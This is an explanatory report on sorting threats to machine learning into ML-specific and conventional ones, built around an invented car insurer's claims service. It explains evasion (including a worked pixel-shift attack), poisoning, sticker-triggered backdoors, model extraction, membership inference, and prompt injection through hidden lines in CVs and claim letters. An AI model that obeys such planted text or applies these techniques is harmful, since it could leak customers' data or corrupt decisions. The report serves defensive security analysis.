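# Which threats to machine learning are specific to it and which it shares with other software

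## What a machine learning system is made of and how it can be attacked

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples. A developer gathers data, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit that data. The result, called the model, then handles new inputs. Spam filters, face recognition, fraud detection and chatbots all work this way. They also run on ordinary computers protected by ordinary passwords, so an attacker can exploit what the model has learned or the machines, accounts and code around it.

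Security analysts divide threats to machine learning (ML) systems into ML-specific and conventional ones. An ML-specific threat exploits what a model has learned or how it learns, though other definitions exist. A conventional threat is one that other software also faces. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, warns developers that applications built on machine learning face both.

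### An insurer's claims service

Suppose a car insurer handles claims with two models. One is an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. It classifies the damage in photographs of cars as minor or severe. The other is a language model, the kind behind chatbots. It reads claim letters, looks up each claimant's policy in the customer database and drafts a decision.

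The insurer is invented, but the technology is realistic. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) includes a case study in which an existing model that handles both images and text was trained further on labelled photographs of car damage and then classified them about as well as traditional image models.

| Part | In the claims service | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Photographs from past claims, each with a human assessor's grade | The insurer |
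| Classifier weights | The numbers that training set, which determine every grade | The insurer, which started from a model it downloaded |
| Language model | A general-purpose model that the insurer calls over the internet | A supplier |
| System prompt | The insurer's standing instructions to the language model | The insurer |
| Customer database | Names, addresses, policies, past claims | The insurer |
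| Libraries | Open-source code for decoding images and running models | Outside maintainers write it, the insurer installs it |
| Serving software | The program that takes in a photograph and returns a grade | The insurer |
| Storage, servers, network | Rented machines and the connections between them | A cloud company and the insurer |
| Accounts | Staff logins, and the keys with which programs call one another | The insurer |

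The supporting infrastructure consists of libraries, serving software, storage, servers, networks and accounts. The supply chain includes everything that comes from outside, such as those libraries and any downloaded or hosted models.

OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide maintained by a large group of security practitioners, makes this point: "The model is not the system." Testing the classifier doesn't show whether the insurer's login page is secure. Renting the language model shifts only some of the responsibility to the supplier, and the insurer is still responsible for the prompt, the database permissions it gives the model, and what its own software does with the output.

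### Threats, vulnerabilities, controls and goals

A threat is what could go wrong through an attack or a failure. A vulnerability is the weakness that allows it, and a control is a measure that prevents or limits it. For the claims service, one threat is that a thief copies the customer database. An administrator password that six people share is a vulnerability, and a second login step is a control. One vulnerability can allow several different threats. For example, ENISA lists poor management of access rights as a vulnerability behind threats that include poisoned training data and leaked models.

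Security engineers usually describe the damage in terms of three goals. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, and it fails if a stranger reads a claimant's injury report. Integrity means that data and outputs stay correct and free of tampering, and it fails if a scratched door is graded as severe damage. Availability means that the service works when people need it, and it fails if the service stalls the morning after a hailstorm.

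All three goals apply to models. One attack on availability is specific to them: the sponge example, an input designed to make the model take far longer than usual to process it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, uses the same three goals but replaces the security field's usual term, "confidentiality", with "privacy". For generative models it adds a fourth kind of violation, misuse, in which a user gets around the restrictions the model's owner has placed on its outputs.

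### Attacks through the model

In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and ENISA compares it to an optical illusion for the algorithm. For example, a garage owner might alter a photograph of a dented door so slightly that a human assessor notices no difference, while the classifier grades the damage as severe. He can do this without seeing inside the model. One way is to submit variants and watch the grades, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Another is to build a substitute model and find a picture that fools it, because the same picture often fools the original.

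The closest experiment to this case is in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025), which used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other, to make small changes to real insurance records. The fraud detector classified the resulting fraudulent claims as legitimate 99% of the time, although the attack used no knowledge of the training data or the model's internals. This is the success rate of the researchers' own attack, so it is little evidence of how often fraudsters do this.

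Fraudsters may well use simpler methods than the optimisation on which the research literature concentrates. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The analysts found 100 adversarial examples among them. Fraudsters had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, and none had used optimisation.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data or the model itself so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. If the insurer retrains its classifier every month on newly settled claims, a dishonest assessor who records scratches as severe damage teaches the next version to do the same. Poisoning is hard because it takes some control over training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that, like the insurer's classifier, kept learning from what outsiders sent them. Around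 2016, for instance, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. BadNets (2017), the first published backdoor by poisoning, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels, so the classifier learned to associate the patch with the wrong label. Our assessor could do the same by putting a yellow sticker on the bumpers of lightly damaged cars and filing their photographs as severe. Once the model has been trained on these photographs, it grades cars with the sticker as severe. It grades other cars as usual, so the insurer's accuracy checks don't reveal the backdoor. The model that the insurer downloaded could also already contain a backdoor, since researchers have found some that survive further training by the next user.

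Model extraction means copying a model or its behaviour by sending it queries rather than by stealing its stored files. A fraud ring uploads thousands of photographs through the claims app, records the grades, and trains its own model on the pairs. The substitute generally won't have exactly the same weights, but if it grades about as well, the ring can use it to test evasions in private.

An attacker can use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on, so in the simplest version the attacker submits a record and checks whether the error falls below a threshold. Someone with a photograph of a neighbour's damaged car could use an unusually confident grade as evidence that the neighbour once made a claim. That leak is small, but it would be serious if the training set came from a study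 of patients with a rare disease.

Prompt injection requires a language model. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A claim letter could hide a similar line in white text on a white page. Because our language model can also query the customer database, the hidden line might also tell it to include another customer's address in the reply.

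### Attacks around the model

Now take three attacks that would work just as well if the insurer had no models at all.

An employee types her password into a fake login page. The thief signs in as her and downloads whatever she could download, which may include the customer database and the file of classifier weights.

The library that decodes photographs has a known flaw that makes it run an attacker's code when it opens a malformed image file. Its maintainers released a corrected version in spring, but the insurer hasn't installed it. Like an evasion attack, this attack arrives as a photograph, but it succeeds before the classifier receives the image.

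An engineer sets up a storage server for an experiment and leaves it open to the internet without a login. Anyone who finds the server can view or replace the training photographs stored on it.

The harm alone doesn't show which kind of threat caused it. OWASP makes this point about training data, whose confidentiality an attacker can break by hacking into the database or by membership inference. The insurer's loss may look much the same either way, but the attacker's route differs, and so does the weakness that needs addressing.

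### An evasion worked through

The weakness behind an evasion is easiest to see in the simplest kind of model, a linear classifier. Let the photograph have 1,000 pixels, each with a brightness *x* between 0 and 1. Training has given each pixel a weight *w*, and the score is the weighted sum

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ + *b*

where *b* is a constant. A positive score means "minor", a negative score means "severe". Let every weight be either +0.1 or −0.1, and let the honest photograph of the dented door score +0.6. The damage is minor, and the classifier has it right.

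The garage owner now changes every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with a weight of +0.1 and brightening those with a weight of −0.1. (This assumes that no pixel is too close to pure black or white to change by that much.) Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.6 to −0.4, and the grade changes to "severe".

A change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which few people would notice. The attack works because all the changes lower the score. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by only about 0.03. If he could change only 100 pixels, the score would fall by 0.1, too little to change the grade. He can read the signs of the weights from a stolen copy of the model. If the app displays the score, he can also find them by brightening one pixel at a time and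 noting whether the score rises, which takes 1,001 queries.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) writes the change to the image as η = ε sign(**w**), where ε is the most any pixel may change. The garage owner uses ε = 0.01 and reverses the sign to lower the score. The limit on each pixel doesn't depend on the image's size, but the effect on the score can grow with the number of pixels.

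Real image classifiers are deep neural networks, which aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a small step of the same kind, along the sign of the network's gradient, often changes their output too. It is less certain that linearity fully explains this in deep networks. Another proposed explanation is that models rely on patterns in images that predict the label but mean nothing to people.

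The weakness is in the weights, not the code. The program multiplied 1,000 brightness values by 1,000 weights and added up the results correctly both times, and a programmer could read every line and find nothing to correct. With the same weights, it may still grade unaltered photographs very well.

### A flaw that a programmer can correct

A flaw in the insurer's customer search page provides a comparison. When a clerk types a surname, the program pastes it into a command written in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a visitor types a piece of SQL instead, the database may run it and return every customer's record. This attack, called SQL injection, has a proper remedy. In a parameterised query, the program passes the surname separately from the command, so the database engine can never treat the surname as an instruction. David C writes that such attacks peaked around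 2010 and are now rare on websites.

The dented door has no such remedy. The insurer can generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This helps, but it usually makes the model less accurate on genuine photographs. Other defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which researchers got around 13 of them, and they regard building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate as an open problem. The classification of prompt injection is disputed. It resembles SQL injection on the surface, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent it, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text.

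For each threat on the insurer's list, somebody has to decide whether it works through what a model has learned or would work against any software. The answer affects who looks for the weakness, who fixes it and whether anyone records it. A security team will scan for old libraries and open servers, but those scans won't find a weakness in the weights, and the data scientists who could test the weights may not be thinking about attackers. A maintainer can patch a library and the insurer can retrain its own classifier, but only the supplier can retrain the language model. A flaw in a widely used image decoder can get an identifier from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public programme that catalogues product vulnerabilities, so every other company with that decoder can look it up. It is much less clear what kind of record, if any, should exist for a set of weights that gives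 the wrong grade to a doctored photograph of a door.

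## Choosing a test for calling a threat specific to machine learning

Analysts who sort threats into ML-specific and conventional ones don't all ask the same question. Suppose an intruder signs in to the insurer's server with a stolen password and changes the numbers in the file of classifier weights. Someone who asks how he got in will call this an ordinary break-in. Someone who asks what he damaged will call it an attack on machine learning. At least five tests are available:

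1. Mechanism: does the attack exploit what the model has learned or how it learns?
2. Substitution: would the threat remain if hand-written rules replaced the model?
3. Asset: does the attack harm a model or its training data?
4. Remedy: does a code patch remove the weakness, or does the owner have to retrain the model or restrict its use?
5. Outcome: does the attack violate a security goal, however it works?

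### Mechanism

So far, this report has used the mechanism test to define ML-specific threats. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, drew the line in much the same place in a draft taxonomy, IR 8269. It noted that AI also includes systems built on knowledge that people write down, but that learning from data adds security problems of its own, both during training and when the trained model handles inputs. (NIST replaced the draft in 2023 with the first version of the taxonomy whose current edition is by Vassilev and colleagues.) The same idea appears in *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. The slides list malicious prompts, poisoned training data and adversarial patches (patterns that make a classifier give wrong answers) as openings for attack that traditional software-controlled machinery doesn't have.

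The main argument for this test is that it helps find the weakness. To apply it, an analyst must identify which property of the system the attack uses, and that tells her whether to look in the weights or in the code. The test distinguishes the doctored photograph of the dented door from the malformed image file that attacks the photo decoder.

The drawback is that she has to know how the attack works. If the insurer sees only a run of wrong grades, it can't yet tell an evasion from tampering with the weights. Many attacks also have several steps. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who hacks into a training database, adds poisoned samples, waits for the next training run and then submits inputs that exploit the corrupted behaviour. Only the hack is conventional, so she has to apply the test to each step separately.

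### Substitution

Substitution is an analyst's thought experiment, not a published criterion. The closest published equivalent is OWASP's list of machine learning threats that also apply to rule-based systems, which OWASP counts as AI. Evasion, extraction and poisoning all have counterparts in these systems. An attacker can look for loopholes in hand-written rules, train his own model on the rules' inputs and outputs, or tamper with the rules or the data that experts consult when writing them.

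Spammers can evade both handwritten and learned spam filters. If a programmer writes a rule that blocks every message containing the word "lottery", a spammer can write "l0ttery" instead. AI Village, a community of security researchers who work on machine learning, believes that the oldest attack on an AI system in commercial use was probably a 2003 attack on a Sophos spam filter that had learned from examples. The attack was word packing, in which the spammer pads a message with harmless words. Spammers and filter makers have been competing ever since.

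Whether evasion counts as a conventional threat depends on how broadly the analyst describes it. Suppose the insurer replaced its classifier with a rule that grades damage by the measured width of the dent. The garage owner's photograph, with every pixel shifted by 0.01 against the sign of its weight, would no longer work, because the weights it targeted are gone. But he could still fool the rule another way, such as by photographing the dent so close up that nobody can judge its size. The threat survives the substitution if it is described as "someone fools the damage grader", but not if it is described as "someone shifts each pixel against the sign of its weight". An analyst can therefore get either answer by choosing her wording, which is a serious fault in a test.

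The test still works in clear cases, where the result is the same however the attack is described. Membership inference fails against rules that an engineer wrote without looking at any past claims, because those rules can't reveal whose claims were in the training data. A stolen password still works. If an attack would succeed against hand-written rules with every step unchanged, there is little reason to call it ML-specific.

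### Asset

OWASP decides which threats to cover by which asset the attacker harms. It covers threats to AI assets, such as training data, and leaves threats to other assets, such as a user database, to other guides. An organisation can apply this test using an inventory of its assets, without knowing any attack techniques. The insurer lists assets such as its training photographs, weights and system prompt, then asks what could happen to each.

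The inventory can turn up things that a security team wouldn't think to guard, such as benchmark data, the examples an owner uses to check that a deployed model still performs well. An attacker could tamper with these examples without having to fool the model. This could make a healthy model appear to be getting worse, so that the owner wastes money on retraining, or it could hide a real decline.

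But the test groups very different attacks together. A thief who downloads the weights with a stolen password and a fraud ring that copies the model through thousands of queries both breach the confidentiality of the same asset, although only the fraud ring exploits anything about the model.

Prompt injection poses a different problem for the asset test. When a hidden line in a claim letter makes the language model disclose another customer's address, the attack harms the customer but leaves the model unchanged. OWASP deals with this by treating the model's behaviour as an asset, and it classes both prompt injection and evasion as threats to the integrity of that behaviour. This is reasonable, but it makes the asset test much more like the mechanism test, because any attack that works by changing what the model does now counts as harming an asset.

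### Remedy

A test based on how a weakness is repaired has practical appeal because security teams spend much of their time installing corrected versions of software. The test can use the distinction between a fix and a mitigation in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system. A mitigation leaves the weakness in place but makes it harder to exploit or less damaging, for example by filtering inputs.

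The paper compares two kinds of flaw. One is a buffer overflow in the machine learning library TensorFlow, a bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The existing system for handling vulnerabilities works well for this bug, since the maintainers fix the code and users update. The other is a flaw in a learning algorithm that leaves the resulting models open to manipulated inputs, and nobody has a fix to release for it.

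The lack of a patch doesn't show that a weakness is specific to machine learning. Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a product can be vulnerable: its configuration, its implementation, the protocol it follows and the algorithm underneath. Ordinary software has weaknesses at all four. When cryptographers found weaknesses in the encryption algorithm DES in the early 1990s, every protocol and program that used DES inherited them, however carefully someone had written the code. At the configuration level, an administrator may leave a Linux server's main program directory open for anyone to change. A patch can't fix this or a stolen password, because the software itself has no flaw.

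The useful part of the question is whether the repair requires retraining the model or restricting its use. Even then, the same attack can get different answers depending on whether the victim kept a clean copy of the model. If the intruder has altered the classifier's weights and the insurer has a clean copy, it restores the file once it has closed the way in. If it has no copy, it has to train the model again.

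### Outcome and the two hats

Under the outcome test, the mechanism doesn't matter. Spring and colleagues define a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten, a definition they take from the SEI's coordination centre for reported flaws. A security policy is what the owner requires the system to protect. The cause of a vulnerability may be a software defect, a design decision or a change in the outside world. One of the paper's authors has pointed out that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes existed. Likewise, a sticker on a stop sign became a security problem for machine learning only once there were self-driving cars.

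The most detailed example is in SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, a reply by three of the institute's researchers to the 2019 draft. They imagine a model that counts the people in each frame of a video. The owner can turn on or off a logging feature that saves a small picture every time the model counts someone.

One owner uses the model to count people at a secure door, where each person must present a badge and type a PIN to enter. The count helps catch anyone who slips in behind a colleague. Another owner, a pharmacy chain, uses the same model to count customers waiting in line so that it can plan staffing. The chain's policy allows only authorised staff to see the count and requires that customers' identities stay protected, so logging has to be off.

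Suppose the model tends to miss people in winter hats. At the door this is a security problem, because an intruder in a hat can follow an employee inside. In the pharmacy it makes the counts less accurate, and branches in cold regions may look quieter than they are. The inaccurate counts are a nuisance and perhaps a source of bias, but they don't violate the policy. SEI describes this as a robustness problem.

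The wearer's intentions don't change this. A hat designed to defeat this model still causes a security violation at the door and is only a robustness concern in the pharmacy. The logging feature has the opposite pattern. It helps the door's owner audit entries, but in the pharmacy an attacker who turns it on violates the customers' privacy.

Under the mechanism test, the adversarial hat is specific to machine learning in both buildings, because both use the same model with the same weakness. Whether the hat is a security matter depends on the owner's policy. A vendor may ask that second question when deciding whether a report about its product describes a vulnerability.

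The pharmacy verdict depends on a policy that SEI wrote for the example. If the chain had required accurate counts, and a rival's staff had worn adversarial hats to make head office cut the branch's hours, the hats would have violated the policy in the pharmacy too. The outcome test is hard to apply when owners have never said what they expect of a model, and allowing for unwritten policies leaves much open to dispute.

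### The tests applied to the insurer

The table applies the five tests to threats against the claims service. The poisoning example assumes that a group of garages submits hundreds of claims with inflated repair bills, which leads human assessors to grade light scratches as severe. The monthly retraining then teaches the classifier to do the same. A "yes" in any of the first four answer columns counts towards calling the threat ML-specific.

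| Threat | Mechanism: exploits what the model learned or how it learns? | Substitution: disappears under hand-written rules? | Asset: harms the model or its training data? | Remedy: needs retraining or restricted use? | Outcome: violates a security goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with a doctored photograph | Yes | No, rules have loopholes too | Only if the model's behaviour counts as an asset | Yes, and retraining helps only in part | Yes, integrity |
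| Poisoning through submitted claims | Yes | Yes, unless staff revise the rules from past claims | Yes | Yes | Yes, integrity |
| Altered weights after a break-in | No | No, the intruder could edit the rules | Yes | No, if the insurer has a clean copy | Yes, integrity |
| Model extraction | Yes | No, queries can copy rules too | Yes | Yes, limits on queries | Yes, confidentiality, if the insurer keeps the model secret |
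| Stolen database password | No | No | Only if the database holds training data | No, the insurer changes the password | Yes, confidentiality |

Poisoning is the only threat with a yes in all four of those columns, and one of those yeses is conditional. Every threat on this list violates a security goal, so the outcome test can't sort them and could only have excluded something from the list.

The tests disagree most sharply about altered weights, which are ML-specific only under the asset test. The intruder needs only permission to write to the file, not a weakness in what the model has learned. This holds whether he understands the weights well enough to make the classifier favour his own cars or wrecks it with random numbers. If he had instead replaced training photographs on the open storage server, the attack would work through the next training run and so pass the mechanism test.

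Mechanism and remedy are separate tests, although they give the same answer in all five rows. They give different answers for the missing backup and for an attack through the language model's replies, described below.

Mechanism looks like the best of the five tests for labelling a single threat, because the result doesn't depend on the insurer's backups, its policy or how broad the analyst's wording is. But mechanism alone leaves out what the attacker harmed, which is what the person responsible for the weights file most needs to know, so it is better to record the two separately.

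### How the OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats

OWASP's guide, the AI Exchange, starts from assets and then divides threats partly by how they work and partly by when they happen. Its chapter *Runtime conventional security threats* explains how these groups fit together.

Someone can attack a model through its input just by using the running system. These attacks include evasion, prompt injection, membership inference and extraction by query, and OWASP regards the way they work as specific to AI.

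Development-time attacks happen while a developer is gathering data and training or obtaining a model. Most are conventional, such as breaking into the training database, though they may make the model misbehave. Development-time attacks also include AI-specific attacks on the supply chain, in which someone offers a poisoned model for download.

The next group is conventional attacks on the running system that have AI-specific consequences. Examples include the intruder editing the live classifier's weights, an attacker stealing those weights from the server's memory, and an attacker breaking into a document store and altering the text that a language model looks up before it answers.

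That leaves generic threats, such as SQL injection. The AI Exchange mentions these and refers the reader to other guides, which already cover them.

OWASP records the attack route as well as the damage, so one kind of damage can appear in several entries. Model theft has three: harvesting the model's inputs and outputs, breaking into the deployed system, and breaking into the development environment. Someone protecting a model will find this more useful than a single entry for model theft.

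The development-time group is the least tidy because it is defined by when an attack happens, not how. The garages that poison the classifier through inflated claims don't break into anything, but they belong in the same group as a hacker who edits the training database because both attacks take effect in training.

A language model's output may include code that attacks the program that displays it. OWASP groups this with conventional runtime attacks because the damage is familiar in web security. But the attacker may have got the code into the output by prompt injection, which OWASP treats as AI-specific.

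### A grid of mechanism and consequence

Cases like that are easier to handle if the analyst records how an attack works separately from what it harms. The mechanism test can form one side of a grid and a version of the asset test the other. A consequence is ML-specific if the harm falls on the model, its training data or the grades and decisions it produces, and conventional if the harm falls on something that other software has too, such as a customer database. The claims service provides an example for each cell.

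| | ML-specific consequence | Conventional consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ML-specific mechanism | The doctored photograph of the dented door gets the wrong grade | A hidden line in a claim letter makes the language model put a script in its reply, and the script runs in a clerk's browser |
| Conventional mechanism | An intruder with a stolen password alters the classifier's weights | SQL injection in the customer search page copies the database |

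Web pages can contain small programs called scripts, which the browser runs as it displays the page. If the insurer's software pastes the language model's reply straight into a page, and the reply contains a script, the clerk's browser runs it with the clerk's access. The script might send customer records to the attacker. Web developers call this cross-site scripting, and their standard remedy is to encode the text before displaying it, so that the browser shows the characters instead of running them.

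That remedy works here too, although the model will still follow lines hidden in letters. The attack began with a weakness that nobody knows how to remove, but a programmer can stop the attack by changing the display code. So the mechanism and remedy tests classify it differently.

The grid classifies threats by the harm the attacker wanted to cause. An analyst who cares more about the model's reply, which was also wrong, could argue that the script belongs in the ML-specific column. Where she places it matters less than using the same rule for every threat on her list.

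An attack with several steps can fall into more than one cell. OWASP describes a thief who breaks into a development environment to steal a model, experiments on the copy until he finds an input that fools it, and then sends that input to the real system. The theft has a conventional mechanism and an ML-specific consequence, while the crafted input is ML-specific in both mechanism and consequence. A single label for the whole attack would leave out one of these classifications. Labeling each step separately lets the insurer see that a better-protected file server would have made the evasion harder to prepare.

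### Garcia's count of "data-centric" threats

Abdullah Garcia, a security architect at the bank JPMorgan Chase, argues that most supposedly AI-specific threats are old ones under new names. He reached this conclusion by assigning each threat in six industry catalogues to its main route of attack. His 2026 slides, *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML*, present this as his own opinion. If he is right, the choice of test matters much less.

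For machine learning in general, he used three catalogues and classified 27 of 42 threats (64%) as "data-centric": 13 of 20 security threats in PLOT4AI, 7 of 10 in OWASP's Machine Learning Top 10, and 7 of 12 in the AI Exchange. He describes these 27 as extensions of long-standing data security problems. For generative AI, he analysed 16 threats, of which 10 use data as the main route and none is unique to generative AI.

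He also counted 70 threats to agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. He found that 4 were truly specific to agents and only 20 were data-centric. One catalogue supplied 55 of the 70, so these totals mostly reflect its contents.

The meaning of the 64% depends on what Garcia counts as data. He includes anything that exists as bits and whose content shapes how the model behaves, such as training data, weights, prompts, documents the model looks up, and the running system's inputs and outputs. He excludes the model's architecture, the training algorithm, computing and network infrastructure, and systems for managing identity and access.

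Under that rule, the first of the insurer's five threats, the doctored photograph, counts as data because it is an input. The inflated claims and the altered weights are data too. Extraction probably also counts, since it works through inputs and outputs. The stolen password, the most conventional of the five, is the clearest candidate for exclusion because it concerns access. "Data-centric" in this sense is very different from "conventional", since it covers most of what would be ML-specific under the mechanism test.

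Garcia's recommendations run into the same difficulty. He wants organisations to verify where data came from, trace how it moves, detect tampering and control access. These measures would help against the garages' inflated claims, because the insurer could trace the suspicious photographs to a few senders. They would do little to stop the doctored photograph of the door, because the garage owner is a real customer, he is allowed to upload pictures, and the file arrives exactly as he sent it. Garcia accepts that defences around the model, such as output filters and adversarial testing, are necessary, but argues that they aren't enough without the data controls. This claim is more modest than his headline and more plausible.

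Garcia uses a different comparison to justify the zero for generative AI. He says every threat has an analogue in "classical AI-ML pipelines", meaning older kinds of machine learning. But an analogue there doesn't make a threat conventional. Even if prompt injection resembles evasion, both may exploit what a model has learned, and neither need exist in a payroll program. Garcia also calls the threats familiar data-security failures, such as poor checking of inputs, but the slides don't match each threat with a failure in ordinary software.

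OWASP takes a similar but more cautious position. It finds that threats to generative AI largely overlap with those to AI in general, and that only a few risks are specific to generative AI. It lists prompt injection among the things that are mainly new with language models. The difference between "a few" and "none" probably depends on how loose a resemblance one accepts as an analogue, which is the same problem the substitution test has.

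Garcia's count also has smaller problems. He calls the 42 threats distinct, but 42 is the sum of 20, 10 and 12, and 27 is the sum of 13, 7 and 7. Data poisoning appears in both OWASP catalogues, so he seems to have counted some threats twice. His slides give totals without showing where he placed each threat, so nobody else can check or repeat the sorting. They are also one practitioner's work, with no sign that a second person classified the same entries.

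One experienced practitioner judged that about two-thirds of the entries in three catalogues have a main route of attack through training data, weights, prompts or other material that shapes a model's behaviour. That count is a decent reason to include such material in an organisation's existing data controls, but it doesn't establish how many of the threats would exist without machine learning. Finding that out would require removing the duplicates, sorting the entries by mechanism and comparing them with threats to ordinary software. Even then, the AI Exchange's entries would reveal little about the overall share of conventional threats, because OWASP leaves most of the generic ones to other guides.

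## Deciding whether to leave supporting infrastructure out of the analysis

OWASP leaves conventional threats to other guides, and ENISA set a similar limit in its 2021 report on securing machine learning algorithms: "Threats against supporting infrastructures are not analysed in this publication." For the claims service, that would seem to exclude the storage server, the network and the staff accounts, though an attacker could reach the classifier through any of them. Whether such an omission does harm depends on what the analyst concludes from the remaining threats.

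### What ENISA covered in 2021

ENISA gives no reason alongside that line and doesn't explain there what counts as supporting infrastructure. It analysed six threats and seven sub-threats, drawn from its own threat landscape of the year before, a literature review and interviews with experts. The table lists them next to the infrastructure mentioned in ENISA's examples and vulnerabilities. ENISA uses "oracle" for attacks that explore a model by sending it chosen inputs and studying the outputs, including model extraction and membership inference.

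| Threat | Sub-threats | Infrastructure that ENISA mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Evasion by someone who knows some or all of the model's internals | None |
| Oracle | None | Poor management of access rights |
| Poisoning | Changed labels | Poor management of access rights |
| Model or data disclosure | Data disclosure, model disclosure | Poor management of access rights, unprotected data in test environments |
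| Compromised application components | None | Poor management of access rights, a compromised open-source library |
| Failure or malfunction | Human error, denial of service through malformed data or a sponge example, unreported incidents | Unreliable hosting, and poor management of access rights under human error |

ENISA left out infrastructure, but its list still includes threats that, under the mechanism test, clearly aren't specific to machine learning. One sub-threat is a project team failing to report a security incident when company policy requires it, which could happen just as easily on a payroll project. ENISA says its table indicates whether each threat is specific to machine learning. It also notes that oracle attacks could count as an ML-specific kind of disclosure, and that it listed them separately to give both proper attention.

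The exclusion didn't fully remove infrastructure from ENISA's analysis either. ENISA's example of compromised components is an attack on an open-source library that developers used to implement the algorithm. Its example of failure or malfunction is an application that is regularly unavailable because a third party hosts its "support infrastructure" at too low a service level. The exclusion uses nearly the same term.

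Including the library example is fairly easy to defend. ENISA describes the threat as one to a component or development tool of the application, so it may count libraries as part of the application and use "supporting infrastructure" to mean only the machines and networks underneath. The hosting example is harder to defend. Perhaps ENISA meant to exclude methods of attacking infrastructure but include the effects on a model's users when infrastructure fails. That would be a sensible limit, but ENISA doesn't state it.

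Infrastructure matters most in ENISA's table of vulnerabilities. ENISA lists "poor access rights management" as a vulnerability behind four of the six threats (oracle attacks, poisoning, disclosure and compromised components) and behind human error, which is part of a fifth. Evasion is the only threat without such an entry. ENISA also lists weak protection of access to the model's components behind the same four threats.

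Suppose everyone in the insurer's claims department can write to the folder that holds the training photographs and their grades, and a resentful clerk uses this access to poison the classifier. ENISA's analysis includes poisoning, but the weakness is in the folder's permissions, and a reader who applied the exclusion of supporting infrastructure strictly would not check them.

ENISA included supporting infrastructure in its analysis. It warns that measures specific to machine learning would give only a partial picture of the work needed, and some of its 37 controls also cover the host machines. The report's analysis is better than its statement of scope, so anyone who uses the report should use the vulnerability table as well as the list of threats.

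### The broader list of 2020

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) covers much more, describing 74 threats in eight categories: malicious activity, eavesdropping and hijacking, physical attacks, unintentional damage, failures, outages, disasters and legal problems. Some threats appear in several categories because they can happen on purpose or by accident. The list includes floods, network outages, attackers who overwhelm cloud storage with traffic, and dependence on a single supplier, which ENISA concedes may not be a cybersecurity threat.

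Many of these entries would be little help to someone analysing the insurer's classifier. A fire can destroy an AI system's hardware, but it can destroy a payroll system's too, and the insurer presumably already has a plan for fires. ENISA's categories for physical attacks, outages and disasters contain nine entries in total, and for seven of these the only security goal at risk is availability. Those seven are about the service stopping, so they don't help anyone work out how a model could give wrong grades.

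Other entries on infrastructure do help with that. In one, an attacker replaces a legitimate model file with a poisoned one, possibly by exploiting a weakness at the cloud provider. In another, a data set accepts updates from a group of sensors, and an administrator then adds that group to several larger ones. This makes it hard to check what each sensor is allowed to change, so an ordinary administrative mistake can give an untrusted source unintended rights to write training data.

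The entry on data poisoning is the most useful here because it describes two ways an attacker can reach the data. He may have legitimate access, like the garages that submit inflated claims, or he may get illegitimate access by exploiting weak authentication or authorisation, like a thief with a stolen storage password.

Even this list only briefly covers threats to communication networks, to the sensors that collect data, and to the cloud infrastructure that ENISA says most AI systems rely on. ENISA refers readers to its separate publications on these and tells them to use the documents together for a comprehensive risk assessment. It also left the detailed study of vulnerabilities for later, because they depend on the particular use of a system. The 2021 report has a much shorter list but connects each threat to vulnerabilities and controls.

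### Where NIST's taxonomy draws the line

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe their field as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning systems, which is close to the mechanism test. Besides the model, they consider the data, the processes for training, testing and deployment, and the software around the model, for instance where a generative model can access private data or use tools that act on the outside world. They add that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model.

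Their stated scope excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. ENISA's 2021 list includes some failures of this kind, such as those from human error and unreliable hosting, so someone who combines the two documents shouldn't assume that they leave out the same things.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's capabilities and access, which gives an analyst a way to leave infrastructure out of her analysis. If an attacker has stolen the password to the storage that holds a classifier's training photographs, she can record that he is able to change the photographs. She then works out what he could do to the classifier with that capability and leaves the theft to someone else. Research papers on attacks also often begin by stating what the attacker can see and change.

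This method has the advantage of keeping the break-in visible as a condition of the attack. But a list of capabilities shows only what an attack requires, not how easily an attacker could meet the requirement. Somebody has to examine the storage server to find that out.

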